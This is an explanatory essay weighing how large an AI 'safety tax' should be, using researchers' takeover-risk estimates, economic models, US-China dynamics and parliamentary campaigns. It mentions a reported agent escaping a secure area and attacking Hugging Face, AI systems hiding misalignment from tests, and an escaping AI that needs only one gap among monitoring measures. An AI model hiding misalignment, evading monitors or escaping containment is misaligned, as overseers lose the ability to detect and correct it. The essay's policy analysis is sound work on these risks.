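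On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman asked frontier developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Like a responsible scaling policy, the proposal is a conditional tax. Developers would have to show that their safeguards work before crossing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes them as saying that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control of the future.

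Companies need a common measure to set a shared limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested perplexity a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a pretrained model predicts the next fragment of text. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. Researchers usually give the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions.

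OpenAI calculates its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. That loss fell from about 0.99 at the time of GPT-3.5 to about 0.76, the level at which the models began solving open problems in mathematics. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1. The measure is appealing because it changes smoothly and a company knows it before the months of work that turn the model into a product.

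Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic, published his company's figures on December 4 and raised two main objections to using loss as the measure. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so a loss of 0.8 at one doesn't mean the same thing at another. The measure also misses everything after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability, because o1 had far more reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good results. If developers could not improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

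The first objection looks fixable, since an outside body could keep a secret set of code and test every company's model on it. The second is more serious. Companies would respond to a limit by giving up capability where the rule measured it and recovering some of it elsewhere, much as a developer could relabel ordinary work as safety research to meet a spending rule. A limit on several measures would be harder to get around, but also harder to agree on. The Rupture Brief notes that neither of OpenAI's essays includes outside checks, whereas Kaplan suggests evaluators who work inside each company.

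### Whether companies may agree to slow down

Companies that agree to delay a product can break competition law, because their customers get less for their money. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic's Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow exemption to let companies discuss safety, while OpenAI's Altman had said safety work need not wait for one.

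In the two-company example, each company gains $9 billion in expected value when both pay the tax, all of it from a lower chance of disaster. But companies could make a similar profit by agreeing to spend less on competing, which would benefit no one else. A court might find the issue awkward because an outsider would need to see the risk figures to tell whether the profit came from greater safety or weaker competition.

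Gan suggests separating agreements about safety standards and the pace of research from agreements about prices or output. Under US Department of Justice guidance, courts can weigh the benefits and harms of qualifying joint research and standard-setting instead of condemning them outright. An agreement on pace is less certain to qualify, because slower research also delays products. A law firm that Gan cites says even the accord's promise of regular meetings to set standards may raise concerns.

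Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in November opposed a formal exemption, but they welcomed guidance from regulators. Companies can also avoid the antitrust problem by asking Congress to set the pace by law, or by each slowing down on its own while watching the others, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Neither requires companies to agree on anything among themselves. The second option depends on how much companies can see of each other's work. The lawsuit may make executives more careful about discussing a slowdown in public, which would make it harder for each company to know what the others intend.

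### The argument that slowing down helps China

A US law can bind every American developer but can't bind Chinese ones. Amodei therefore rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. In an essay on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

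Even on this view, the United States has room for some delay. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a six-week delay set the whole American frontier back that long while China kept its pace, it would use up between 12 and 23 percent of that lead. The pretraining delay Anthropic chose would use up about 1 percent, according to the forecasters' estimate.

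Some of the safety tax may protect the lead. Anthropic wanted the six weeks partly to improve the security of its model weights, the files that contain a trained model. If a theft would wipe out a nine-month lead, six weeks is worth giving up when the extra security makes theft at least 15 percentage points less likely. If the true delay is two or three days, a reduction of 1 point is enough.

The lead may also shrink by less than the length of the delay. Chinese developers can train their models on the answers of American ones, a technique called distillation, so slower progress in America could slow them down too. The reader who gave the 80 and 60 percent example thinks American companies have made distillation harder and Chinese companies have started to fall behind as a result, though this is a guess about private business decisions. If it is right, there would be more room for safety.

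Restricting chip exports to China is another way to make room for safety measures, and Amodei wants to keep those controls. The model by Jensen and colleagues only partly supports this. In it, risk is low when one competitor is overwhelmingly ahead, but a lead of 6 to 12 months doesn't seem that large. A small lead can be worse than none, because the competitor behind may give up safety to catch up.

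The larger disagreement is over how much time safety needs. Lifland thinks it will take many years of slower development to make the risk very small, far longer than the American lead. He therefore considers a deal with China probably necessary, and wants the United States to pause AI research soon, partly to show China that it is serious. Amodei seems to think that the right choices at home can solve most of the problem. The United States can slow down for a few months without losing its lead, but no export control will extend that lead enough to allow a ten-year delay.

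### What China has said, and what each side would need to know

Chinese leaders now talk about losing control of AI. Seth Herd notes in *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* that President Xi Jinping, speaking at the 2026 World AI Conference, called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and keep AI under human control at all times. In November, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

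These statements make it harder to argue that China would never consider a slowdown, but they don't show that it would accept one. Herd thinks Xi worries about AI that empowers Chinese citizens as well as AI that escapes human control, and a government can address the first worry through censorship without slowing AI development. Amodei and Altman also say that AI must stay under human control, yet both are still building more capable models.

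Fudenberg and Koh think their results may apply to the United States and China. In their model, restraint depends on both sides regarding the danger as high, so Washington would need to know whether Beijing believes its own warnings, and Beijing would need to know the same about Washington. Evidence from inside a government is scarce, but actions that require sacrifice are informative. A country that held back a finished AI system after a bad test result would reveal more about its beliefs than it could in a speech.

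Each side would also need to know how capable the other's unreleased models are and how soon it would notice cheating. If a secret project kept up METR's doubling time of 3.6 months while everyone else stood still, after six months undetected its models could complete tasks about three times as long. Inspectors can look for large data centers, but better algorithms are much harder to detect.

The two countries also start from different positions, with the United States ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's version of restraint, the firm that is behind keeps racing until it catches up, and the leader pauses once it is too far ahead of the safety standard. That arrangement would probably appeal to China but not to the United States. If both slowed down equally, the American lead would survive, which China might see as the real purpose of the deal. So China would need some assurance that it wasn't agreeing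 to permanent second place, and the United States would need to know that China would stop once it had caught up.

The White House has taken steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help each government learn how dangerous the other thinks AI is, but it won't reveal a hidden model. Herd suggests starting with modest measures, such as safety rules that each government imposes on its own developers and direct contact on alignment between the two countries' laboratories. These measures need less trust than the agreement in *AI 2040: Plan A*.

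A smaller safety tax does less damage if a country misjudges its rival. If the United States slowed down by six weeks and China cheated, the United States would keep most of its lead. If it stopped for two years and China cheated, it would lose that lead long before the stop ended. A long delay needs inspections that neither country has yet accepted, while a short one needs hardly any verification.

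## How much risk cheap and costly measures would remove

A short delay is easier to agree on than a long one, but that only matters if the short one makes AI noticeably safer. The second premise of the argument for moderation is that the first increments of a safety tax remove the most risk. Nobody can measure this directly, because these AI systems don't exist yet. The best evidence is a few researchers' estimates of how much risk would remain under plans of different sizes.

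### Five levels of political will

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, published one such set of estimates in October 2025. Greenblatt describes five plans, each needing more political will than the next and giving safety researchers more lead time. Charbel Raphael, head of the think tank CeSIA, put Greenblatt's estimates of takeover risk in a table, along with the odds of each plan.

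| Plan | Who makes the effort | Lead time for safety work | Takeover risk | Chance of this plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, under a strong international agreement | About 10 years | 7% | 5% |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | 13% | 10% |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | 20% | 25% |
| D | A small team inside a company | Almost none | 45% | 45% |
| E | Almost nobody | None | 75% | 15% |

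All of these figures are one researcher's judgments. Greenblatt placed second out of 413 entries in a 2025 AI forecasting contest, according to *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, but predicting a year of AI progress is very different from predicting how a ten-year treaty would turn out. The figures are roughly consistent with Greenblatt's overall estimate of takeover risk. Weighting each plan's risk by its odds gives 38 percent, close to the 35 percent Greenblatt gives in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*.

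The next table shows what each step up would achieve, using the middle of each range of lead times.

| Step | Risk removed | Share of remaining risk removed | Extra lead time | Risk removed per extra month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E to D | 30 points | 40% | Almost none | Not meaningful |
| D to C | 25 points | 56% | 5.5 months | 4.5 points |
| C to B | 7 points | 35% | 18.5 months | 0.4 points |
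| B to A | 6 points | 46% | 96 months | 0.06 points |

If Greenblatt is right, this strongly supports the premise. A month of delay between Plans D and C removes about 70 times as much risk as a month between Plans B and A. The largest drop comes from going from nobody trying to a small team trying with limited computing power. The exact lead times don't change the order. Even if Plan C took its full nine months, each month would remove 2.8 points of risk, compared with at most 2.3 for the step from C to B.

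The later steps also fit Cotton-Barratt's rule that each doubling of effort achieves about the same amount. Each doubling of lead time removes 3.3 points between Plans C and B and 2.6 points between B and A. But this may only show that Greenblatt had a similar rule of thumb in mind.

Charbel Raphael objects that Plan B assumes the United States can spend one to three years on safety while China keeps working, which requires a lead it may not have. He asked Anthropic's model Claude to allow for this, and Claude raised the estimated risk under Plan B from 13 to about 27 percent, with a range of 15 to 45. A language model's guess isn't worth much, but the objection is a good one. Amodei puts the American lead at 6 to 12 months, so even his upper figure only just reaches the one-year minimum that Plan B needs. Greenblatt's brief reply to the objection suggested sabotaging Chinese AI companies.

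Plan C has the same problem within the United States. It needs one company to be two to nine months ahead of the others, but *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes a review of earlier forecasts that found the gap between the leading developers in 2025 was closer to zero to two months. If no company has a lead it can use for safety work, doing the same few months of work would require a rule that slows every American developer. Such a rule could slow each company by no more than Plan C would slow the leader, but it would need a government's agreement as well as a company's.

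### Greenblatt's lower estimate for the largest plan

In 2026 Greenblatt raised his estimate of takeover risk under Plan A from 7 percent to about 19 percent, compared with about 45 percent under Plan D. Plan A would therefore remove 58 percent of the risk in Plan D, down from 84 percent by his earlier figures.

He explained that the reduction depends a lot on how well governments carry out the plan and whether their political will is robust and focused on the right problem. A near-ideal Plan A would have roughly half the risk, or about 10 percent. Part of the change may also come from new definitions, since the later figures use the plans as defined in *AI 2040: Plan A*, the scenario Greenblatt coauthored.

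Greenblatt has also said that Plan A is reasonably robust to partial or lower-quality implementation. The two statements are compatible, because a badly run agreement could be twice as dangerous as a well-run one and still be much safer than a race. But the revision weakens the case for the largest safety tax, because governments would have to make most of the sacrifices of a long slowdown whether or not they ran it well.

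Hamamoto reports that Greenblatt put takeover risk at about 20 percent in the scenario's version of Plan C, where the leading company gives up part of its lead. Taken literally, this means Plan A's decade of international restraint would remove only one more percentage point of risk than a few months of restraint by one company, which could greatly weaken the case for Plan A. The comparison probably isn't fair to Plan A, though, because the 20 percent describes one particular storyline, while the 19 percent for Plan A seems to cover good and bad versions of the agreement.

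### How much a few months would achieve

Greenblatt's coauthors expect a short delay to remove much less risk than he does. Eli Lifland made his own estimates for a supplement to the scenario, assuming that each plan starts in early 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project and used to work at OpenAI, is more pessimistic about a race than Greenblatt or Lifland. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, recorded in July 2026, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent even under Plan A. The table combines these figures with others that Hamamoto reports.

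| Source of estimate | Risk under Plan D | Risk under Plan C | Risk under Plan A | Share of the drop from D to A that Plan C achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 2025 | 45% | 20% | 7% | 66% |
| Greenblatt, 2026 | 45% | About 20% | 19% | 96% |
| Lifland | 75% | 60% | 28% | 32% |
| Kokotajlo | 90% | About 70% | 15–30% | About 30% |

The rows use somewhat different definitions, so small differences between them mean little. Kokotajlo's range for Plan A runs from his figure in the interview to the highest takeover risk any of the scenario's authors gave for it. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in his precise numbers, but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D.

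Lifland's figures support the premise as clearly as Greenblatt's do. He estimates that Plan C slows the most dangerous period of AI development by only about a month compared with Plan D, and removes 15 points of risk. Plan A slows it by nearly five more years and removes another 32 points, or about half a point per month. The first month therefore removes far more risk than any later month, but it still leaves most of the danger in place, because about two-thirds of the total reduction comes from the five years that follow.

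If plans are judged by their chance of adoption multiplied by the risk they remove, the last column is also the break-even point between Plans A and C. On Greenblatt's 2025 figures, Plan A is the better plan to ask for only if its chance of adoption is at least 66 percent of Plan C's. On Lifland's, 32 percent is enough. Greenblatt thought in 2025 that Plan A was a fifth as likely as Plan C, which is below the break-even point on anyone's figures, and he concluded that most effort should go into Plans C and D. But his odds were a forecast, and a campaign might change them.

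Lifland's estimates of effort show diminishing returns too. Under Plan D, safety researchers would do about 200 years of work in total and have the equivalent of 500,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for a year. Under Plan A, they would do a million years of work, 5,000 times as much, and have 200,000 times as much computing power. But this would cut the risk by a little under two-thirds.

Kokotajlo gave 80,000 Hours several reasons to think a few months isn't enough. An AI system that knows it is misaligned might hide this until it no longer needs to, so developers can't simply test for the problem, fix it and test again. They might also have to change their methods several times on the way to superintelligence, and sometimes stop and redo a training run. He compares the safety tax to the cost of a car's seat belts and airbags, and thinks nobody can build an aligned superintelligence at maximum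 speed. He thinks even a decade probably wouldn't be enough if only humans did the research, but a few years might be with a billion trustworthy AI researchers working at 100 times human speed.

The disagreement is largely about whether serious failures will be visible. If they are, a company with a few spare months can find and fix many of them. But if a capable system can hide the failure that matters most, the company might get reassuring test results in those months without making the system much safer.

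### Forty fairly easy measures

Greenblatt's colleague Buck Shlegeris has made a well-known argument for cheap measures. He says he once thought solving misalignment would take some brilliant insight, but now sees a list of about 40 things, "none of which seem that hard," that would probably remove much of the problem. They include several kinds of testing, monitoring and security. He has also become much more pessimistic about how many of these measures AI companies have the time or willingness to carry out.

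A long list of easy measures can still add up to a large safety tax. Charbel Raphael guesses that having a cheaper AI model monitor a stronger one would add about 10 percent to the cost of everyday use, though he hasn't tested that setup. If all 40 measures cost that much, they would make AI five times as expensive. At 1 percent each, they would add 40 percent. Many of them probably take mostly staff time rather than computing power, and companies could share some of that work, which their safety teams may now be duplicating.

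People disagree about which AI systems the claim covers. Some recall Shlegeris saying he meant systems of roughly human ability. Advocates who quote the claim to support regulation also limit it to current and near-future systems. Skeptics doubt that existing practices would provide most of the available safety even for those systems.

How much risk the measures would remove may depend on how they combine. Suppose there are 40 measures, and each independently removes 5 percent of the remaining risk. The first ten would remove 40 percent of the original risk, the last ten only 9 percent, and all 40 together 87 percent. If the measures were equally hard to adopt, a company that adopted just the first ten would get nearly half the benefit for a quarter of the effort.

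Now suppose an AI system is trying to escape and needs only one gap. If it reliably finds any gap, 39 measures might be little better than none, and risk would drop substantially only once every gap was closed. Systems of roughly human ability will probably miss some gaps, so the first model may describe them fairly well. A superintelligence would miss far fewer. A small safety tax could therefore be excellent value for the next few generations of AI and poor value later.

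Cheap measures can also show whether more expensive ones are needed. If companies reported incidents and had to argue in writing that each model was safe, regulators would be more likely to notice when existing methods began to fail. This is a good reason to adopt cheap measures even if they aren't enough. They would be less useful for detecting the failures Kokotajlo worries about, since a system that hid its misalignment would produce no incidents to report.

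AI companies could do much more to improve their safety practices just by copying what other companies already do. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI developers manage risk, gave its highest 2024 score, 35 percent, to Anthropic. A company that combined the best practices found across developers would have scored 59 percent.

These ratings are two years old, and they assess how companies manage risk, so a score of 59 percent doesn't mean that 59 percent of the danger is gone. They do show that companies had left known measures unused, which is consistent with the premise. Some of the gaps were in basic procedure. Anthropic, for instance, has acknowledged that it accidentally trained models, more than once, in a way that could make their written reasoning less honest. Developers read that reasoning to catch misbehavior, and avoiding the mistake should take few resources.

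### How large a tax would be worth paying

A measure can be poor value compared with earlier ones and still be worth its cost. To find out how much society should pay, one needs to put a value on the risk removed. The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, starts from the figure of about $10 million per life that US agencies use to judge safety rules. On that basis, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth

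0.01 × $10,000,000 = $100,000 per person

This is more than annual economic output per American (about $85,000), but it is a one-time sum for protecting the rest of a person's life. Spread over 10 to 20 years, it comes to $5,000 to $10,000 a year, or roughly 6 to 12 percent of output. The calculation counts only people alive today.

For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3 percent. Jones points out that nobody knows whether that was the right amount. The pandemic shows that a society can accept a very large cost for safety, though in that case people could see the deaths they were trying to prevent.

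The $100,000 is what it would be worth to remove the risk completely. Jones therefore adds a formula for how much of it money can remove:

remaining risk = (1 − φ) × δ + φ × δ × e^(−αx)

Here δ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, x is the amount spent and α is how effective the spending is. The exponential term means each dollar removes less risk than the one before. Jones assumes these diminishing returns, so his results aren't evidence for them.

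In Jones's main example, the risk is 1 percent and arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's economic output would remove half of that removable part. He finds it is best to spend 15.8 percent of output every year. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best annual spending, as a share of output |
|---|---|
| Main example | 15.8% |
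| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| $5 million per life instead of $10 million | 8.3% |
| Risk arrives after 5 years | 16.9% |
| Risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people also count, in numbers equal to today's population | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with a wide range of assumptions, including risks from 0 to 2 percent. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1 percent of output a year. Spending at least 1 percent was best in 65 percent of the simulations, and spending nothing was best in 33 percent. In the table, caring about future people raises the best amount the most, but whether to spend at all depends on the size of the risk and the effectiveness of spending. If the risk were a tenth as large, or spending were a fifth as effective, the best amount would be zero.

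These percentages look too high for the risks Jones attaches to them. In the main example, spending a full year's output, or $85,000 per person, lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, but the recommended 15.8 percent a year would cost about $134,000 per person over the decade. The likely cause is mismatched units in this preliminary draft, which seems to measure income over ten-year periods but the value of a life in single years of consumption. That would overstate the benefits tenfold.

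If so, Jones's spending figures apply to risks ten times as large as the ones he states. The best amount to spend each year would be 15.8 percent of output against a 10 percent risk, 8.3 percent against a 5 percent risk, and nothing against a 1 percent risk if spending is no more effective than in his main example. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Very large spending still looks justified for anyone who accepts those estimates.

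Cheap measures are worth adopting even if they lower risk only slightly. At $10 million per life, a measure that costs $10 per person is worthwhile if it lowers everyone's risk of death by one in a million. Spending 1 percent of output for a year, or $850 per person, is worthwhile if it lowers that risk by about 0.009 percentage points. Greenblatt estimates that moving from Plan D to Plan C would lower risk by 25 percentage points.

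Jones thinks society is very likely spending too little, but he gives no figure for current spending. No reliable figure seems to exist, partly because safety work is hard to separate from ordinary product development.

The same arithmetic applies to a long delay. By Greenblatt's 2025 figures, each year of delay that Plan A adds to Plan B removes 0.75 percentage points of takeover risk. If a takeover would kill everyone, that reduction is worth $75,000 per person, so the delay would be worthwhile unless it cost Americans nearly a full year's output for every year it lasted. With his 2026 figure for Plan A and a risk of about 20 percent for Plan C, each extra year removes only about 0.1 percentage points, worth roughly $10,000 per person.

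Delay could also lead to more deaths. If advanced AI would lower the yearly death rate by 0.1 percentage points through better medicine, each year of delay would cancel out the smaller of those two reductions, but only about an eighth of the larger one. Whether a ten-year slowdown is worthwhile therefore depends heavily on how well governments would run it, which is the main thing Greenblatt changed his mind about.

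## The case for asking for more

Many people accept that more demanding plans are harder to pass but still think asking for less is a mistake. They argue that a small safety tax achieves almost nothing if alignment is very hard, that political will can grow to support a larger plan, that a weak law may use up the demand for a strong one, and that companies will fight weak and strong laws about equally hard. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Greenblatt and colleagues, is the most detailed plan that asks for far more than today's politics would allow.

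### What Plan A and Plan S involve

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project announced Plan A, the plan in its *AI 2040*, as a recommendation rather than a prediction, and called it "the least bad plan we currently know of." According to 80,000 Hours, the authors see a 5 to 20 percent chance that it or something like it happens. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is "still good to recommend what would actually be good" even to an audience that probably won't listen (quoted in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*).

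In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China hold it off until 2040. They start by taking joint control of advanced AI chips. Only a handful of companies design or make these chips, so inspectors can track new ones from the factory, and they use customer records and electricity use to find most of the old ones. Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the scenario, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the team estimates inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. The chips then go into licensed data centers that both countries' auditors can enter.

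Both countries let AI improve under a shared limit until the mid-2030s, when it matches the best human experts. They stop there and put huge numbers of these systems to work on alignment, inside data centers built to keep them from escaping. Developers publish their research methods throughout, so outsiders can spot unsafe practices and lagging companies can catch up.

Checking that both sides comply costs little compared with the rest of the plan. 80,000 Hours puts the initial hardware in the single-digit billions of dollars, plus perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent of the cost of each new data center, or $50 million to $500 million for a $50 billion data center. But much of this equipment doesn't exist yet. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* points out that the project's own assessment lists core parts of the work as not started or not on track.

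The main sacrifice is the ten-year wait for superintelligence. Even that might not feel like one, because the economy in the scenario roughly doubles every year and a public dividend supports people who lose their jobs to AI. Voters would notice the delay much more if growth were closer to normal.

The scenario also describes Plan S, which shuts down AI development. The authors are sympathetic to it but doubt that it would last. Alexander cites arms-control deals as precedents. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. If a shutdown ended the same way, development would resume at full speed.

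Hidden projects are another reason to prefer Plan A. The team calculates that a government could build a dangerous AI in secret with the 1.5 percent of chips that inspectors miss, but that it would take more than ten years. The open projects can stay ahead of the secret one under Plan A because they keep advancing, whereas under Plan S they stop and the secret project eventually passes them. A shutdown would also give up most of AI's benefits. Still, Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he might switch to Plan S if it proved more feasible and more stable.

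Plan A is also a political compromise, since its demands are limited by an estimate of what governments could agree to and sustain. That estimate is far more optimistic than Christiano's or Karnofsky's.

### If alignment is very hard

If safety efforts reduce risk substantially only above a high threshold, a few weeks of extra testing would remove almost no risk, even if the measure passed easily. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, thinks even Plan A probably falls short. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* quotes his prediction that people working on alignment with AI's help would settle on wrong answers. He suspects the honest conclusion would be to back away from anything like modern methods, but that people would push ahead anyway.

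The usual reply is that nobody knows where the threshold is, and that a modest plan still helps if the threshold is low. Another reply comes from Soares himself, who thinks an attempt at Plan A could produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S. Incident reports and audits might do the same on a smaller scale, though they would miss any failure an AI managed to hide.

A plan can also leave its length open. Plan A lets the pause at expert level continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, so its supporters don't have to agree beforehand on how hard the problem is. A fixed six-week delay doesn't allow this. *The current bottleneck is political will* treats the difficulty of alignment as a reason to build more political will, because more political will would allow more time to solve it. This is right, but it helps only if political will can grow quickly enough.

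### Raising political will

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, made an early case for trying to slow AI down in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), when many people worried about AI thought this was hopeless. She pointed out that societies already hold back many valuable technologies, such as human cloning and geoengineering. She also questioned whether AI was an arms race, since nobody gains by being first to build something that destroys them.

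ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, has been trying to build political will among British legislators since December 2024. Its strategy, set out in *The Direct Institutional Plan*, is to design policies that target superintelligence and the technologies leading to it, then inform everyone with a part in the democratic process, from lawmakers to journalists, and ask them to take a position.

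Gabriel Alfour, who devised the plan, explains the reasoning behind it in *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026). He divides the work into getting people's attention, informing them, persuading them and getting them to act. He says persuasion is the easiest stage, because lawmakers care about staying alive and most of those ControlAI meets have never heard of the danger. Experts had warned him that he could not talk to politicians about extinction, and some advised him to focus on current issues. A little over a year later, 112 British lawmakers supported the campaign. Alfour concludes that policy groups shouldn't start talking about practical compromises until politicians have heard the full case.

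lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, written with a coauthor, compared the campaign with eight others in Britain. Both authors belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI. The table shows the three closest comparisons, with yearly rates worked out from their totals.

| Campaign | Lawmakers who signed | Time taken | Staff working on Parliament | Signed per year |
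|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI (2024) | 125 | 16 months | About 3 | 94 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU (2011) | 87 | 12 months | 3–5 | 87 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill (2020) | 246 | 5.5 years | 1–2 | 45 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate law (2005) | 412 | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 118 |

Nearly half of the politicians ControlAI met who weren't already supporters went on to sign, a remarkable rate for a group that started with no contacts and an unfamiliar subject. But the comparison with Zero Hour slightly overstates ControlAI's success, because 32 of its 125 signatories sit in devolved legislatures such as Scotland's. In Westminster alone, ControlAI gained about 70 signatories a year, or 23 per staff member, while Zero Hour gained roughly 30. However, Zero Hour was working on a much more familiar issue and relied mostly on volunteers.

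The bigger question is how committed the signatories are. One commenter on Alfour's essay counted 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among them, looked up five, and found only one who had said anything about superintelligence. The signatories endorsed binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, but the statement doesn't specify the rules or what they would cost. Another commenter thought that attention and information might be enough to get politicians to sign something vague, but not to pass a law that stops companies from making a lot of money.

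A harder test came in September 2026, when the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted. The bill would ban the development of superintelligence, with penalties that could include large fines or prison, and require the government to seek a global ban, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government said it was not the right approach.

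The ban had about three-quarters as many backers as the milder statement, which 93 members of the two Westminster houses had signed by May. The backers may not be the same people, and the statement had probably gained signatures by September. Still, ControlAI seems to have lost surprisingly little support by making a much larger demand, which favors asking for more. But these were already the most sympathetic lawmakers, and Out-Law notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law. The government has not made either the ban or the milder regulation enough of a priority to pass it.

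ControlAI is now using the same approach abroad. Andrea Miotti reports in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026) that the group had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices by March 2026. Its work also led to hearings on superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament.

Events can change political will faster than a campaign can. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* cites Covid-19, when governments adopted lockdowns and handed out trillions in cash, measures that would have sounded crazy shortly before. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that people in Washington are good at judging what is feasible now but bad at predicting what will be feasible once AI has transformed things.

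AI had an alarming event of its own in July 2026. OpenAI disclosed that an agent it was testing had escaped a secure area and attacked Hugging Face, an AI startup. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) describes reports that the agent was out for a week before OpenAI realized. Luciana Berger, who leads ControlAI's campaign in the House of Lords, could not believe how far down her news feed she had to scroll to find the story. By September, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) was describing bills in Britain and the United States amid growing fears of AI escaping human control. It is hard to tell how much the incident contributed.

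In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Miotti argues that governments should act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. Moderates can agree that waiting is dangerous and still reply that advocates can write a large plan now, keep it ready for a crisis, and lobby for a smaller one in the meantime. Alexander cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in crises, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready shapes the future.

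Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggests making the link explicit. The two sides would agree in advance on triggers, such as unemployment above 25 percent, that would make everyone much more open to a slowdown. But *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* points out that people have often rushed past supposed red lines with almost no hesitation. Political will may also rise too late, since Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028.

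### Stepping stone or substitute

Passing a small measure while preparing a large one works only if the small one doesn't satisfy people. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but left underground tests legal. Fear of radioactive fallout had driven much of the protest against testing. The treaty prevented most of the fallout, protest faded, and the United States and the Soviet Union went on testing underground for nearly three decades. A treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature only in 1996 and has never come into force.

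By contrast, the treaty to protect the ozone layer became stricter. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries only to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, but three years later governments agreed to phase them out completely. The treaty had scheduled regular scientific reviews, and companies were developing substitutes that made the next step cheaper. British climate law also became stricter. The Climate Change Act of 2008, which followed the Big Ask campaign, set a target of cutting emissions by 80 percent by 2050, and Parliament raised it to net zero in 2019.

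Three famous cases can't show how often weak laws lead to strong ones, but they suggest what to look for. The test ban removed the visible harm but left the arms race in place. Similarly, a law to protect children from chatbots could easily become a substitute for stronger laws, because it would satisfy many worried parents without making frontier models any safer. A law that requires incident reports is more likely to lead to stronger laws, because it brings hidden problems to public attention.

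American state AI laws have both weakened and strengthened the laws that followed. New York's governor used California's law to weaken her own state's bill, but Illinois then built on both states' laws and added audits. Greenblatt similarly thinks that badly executed versions of Plan A could grow into better ones, and that verification and very strong transparency would be enough to achieve a good deal.

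### Whether small demands meet less resistance

If companies fought every rule equally hard, advocates would gain little by asking for less. Part of the industry seems to do this. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores after New York had removed the release ban from his RAISE Act, and California business groups kept opposing SB 53 after lawmakers had dropped its audits. In Britain, lgonza counts more than 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry on AI policy, but many were presumably about investment, so the count doesn't show how hard companies would fight a particular rule.

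But Anthropic supported SB 53, and both Anthropic and OpenAI supported the Illinois law. These frontier developers would be much less likely to support a ban on their most important future products. The chance to split the industry is probably the best practical argument for a moderate demand.

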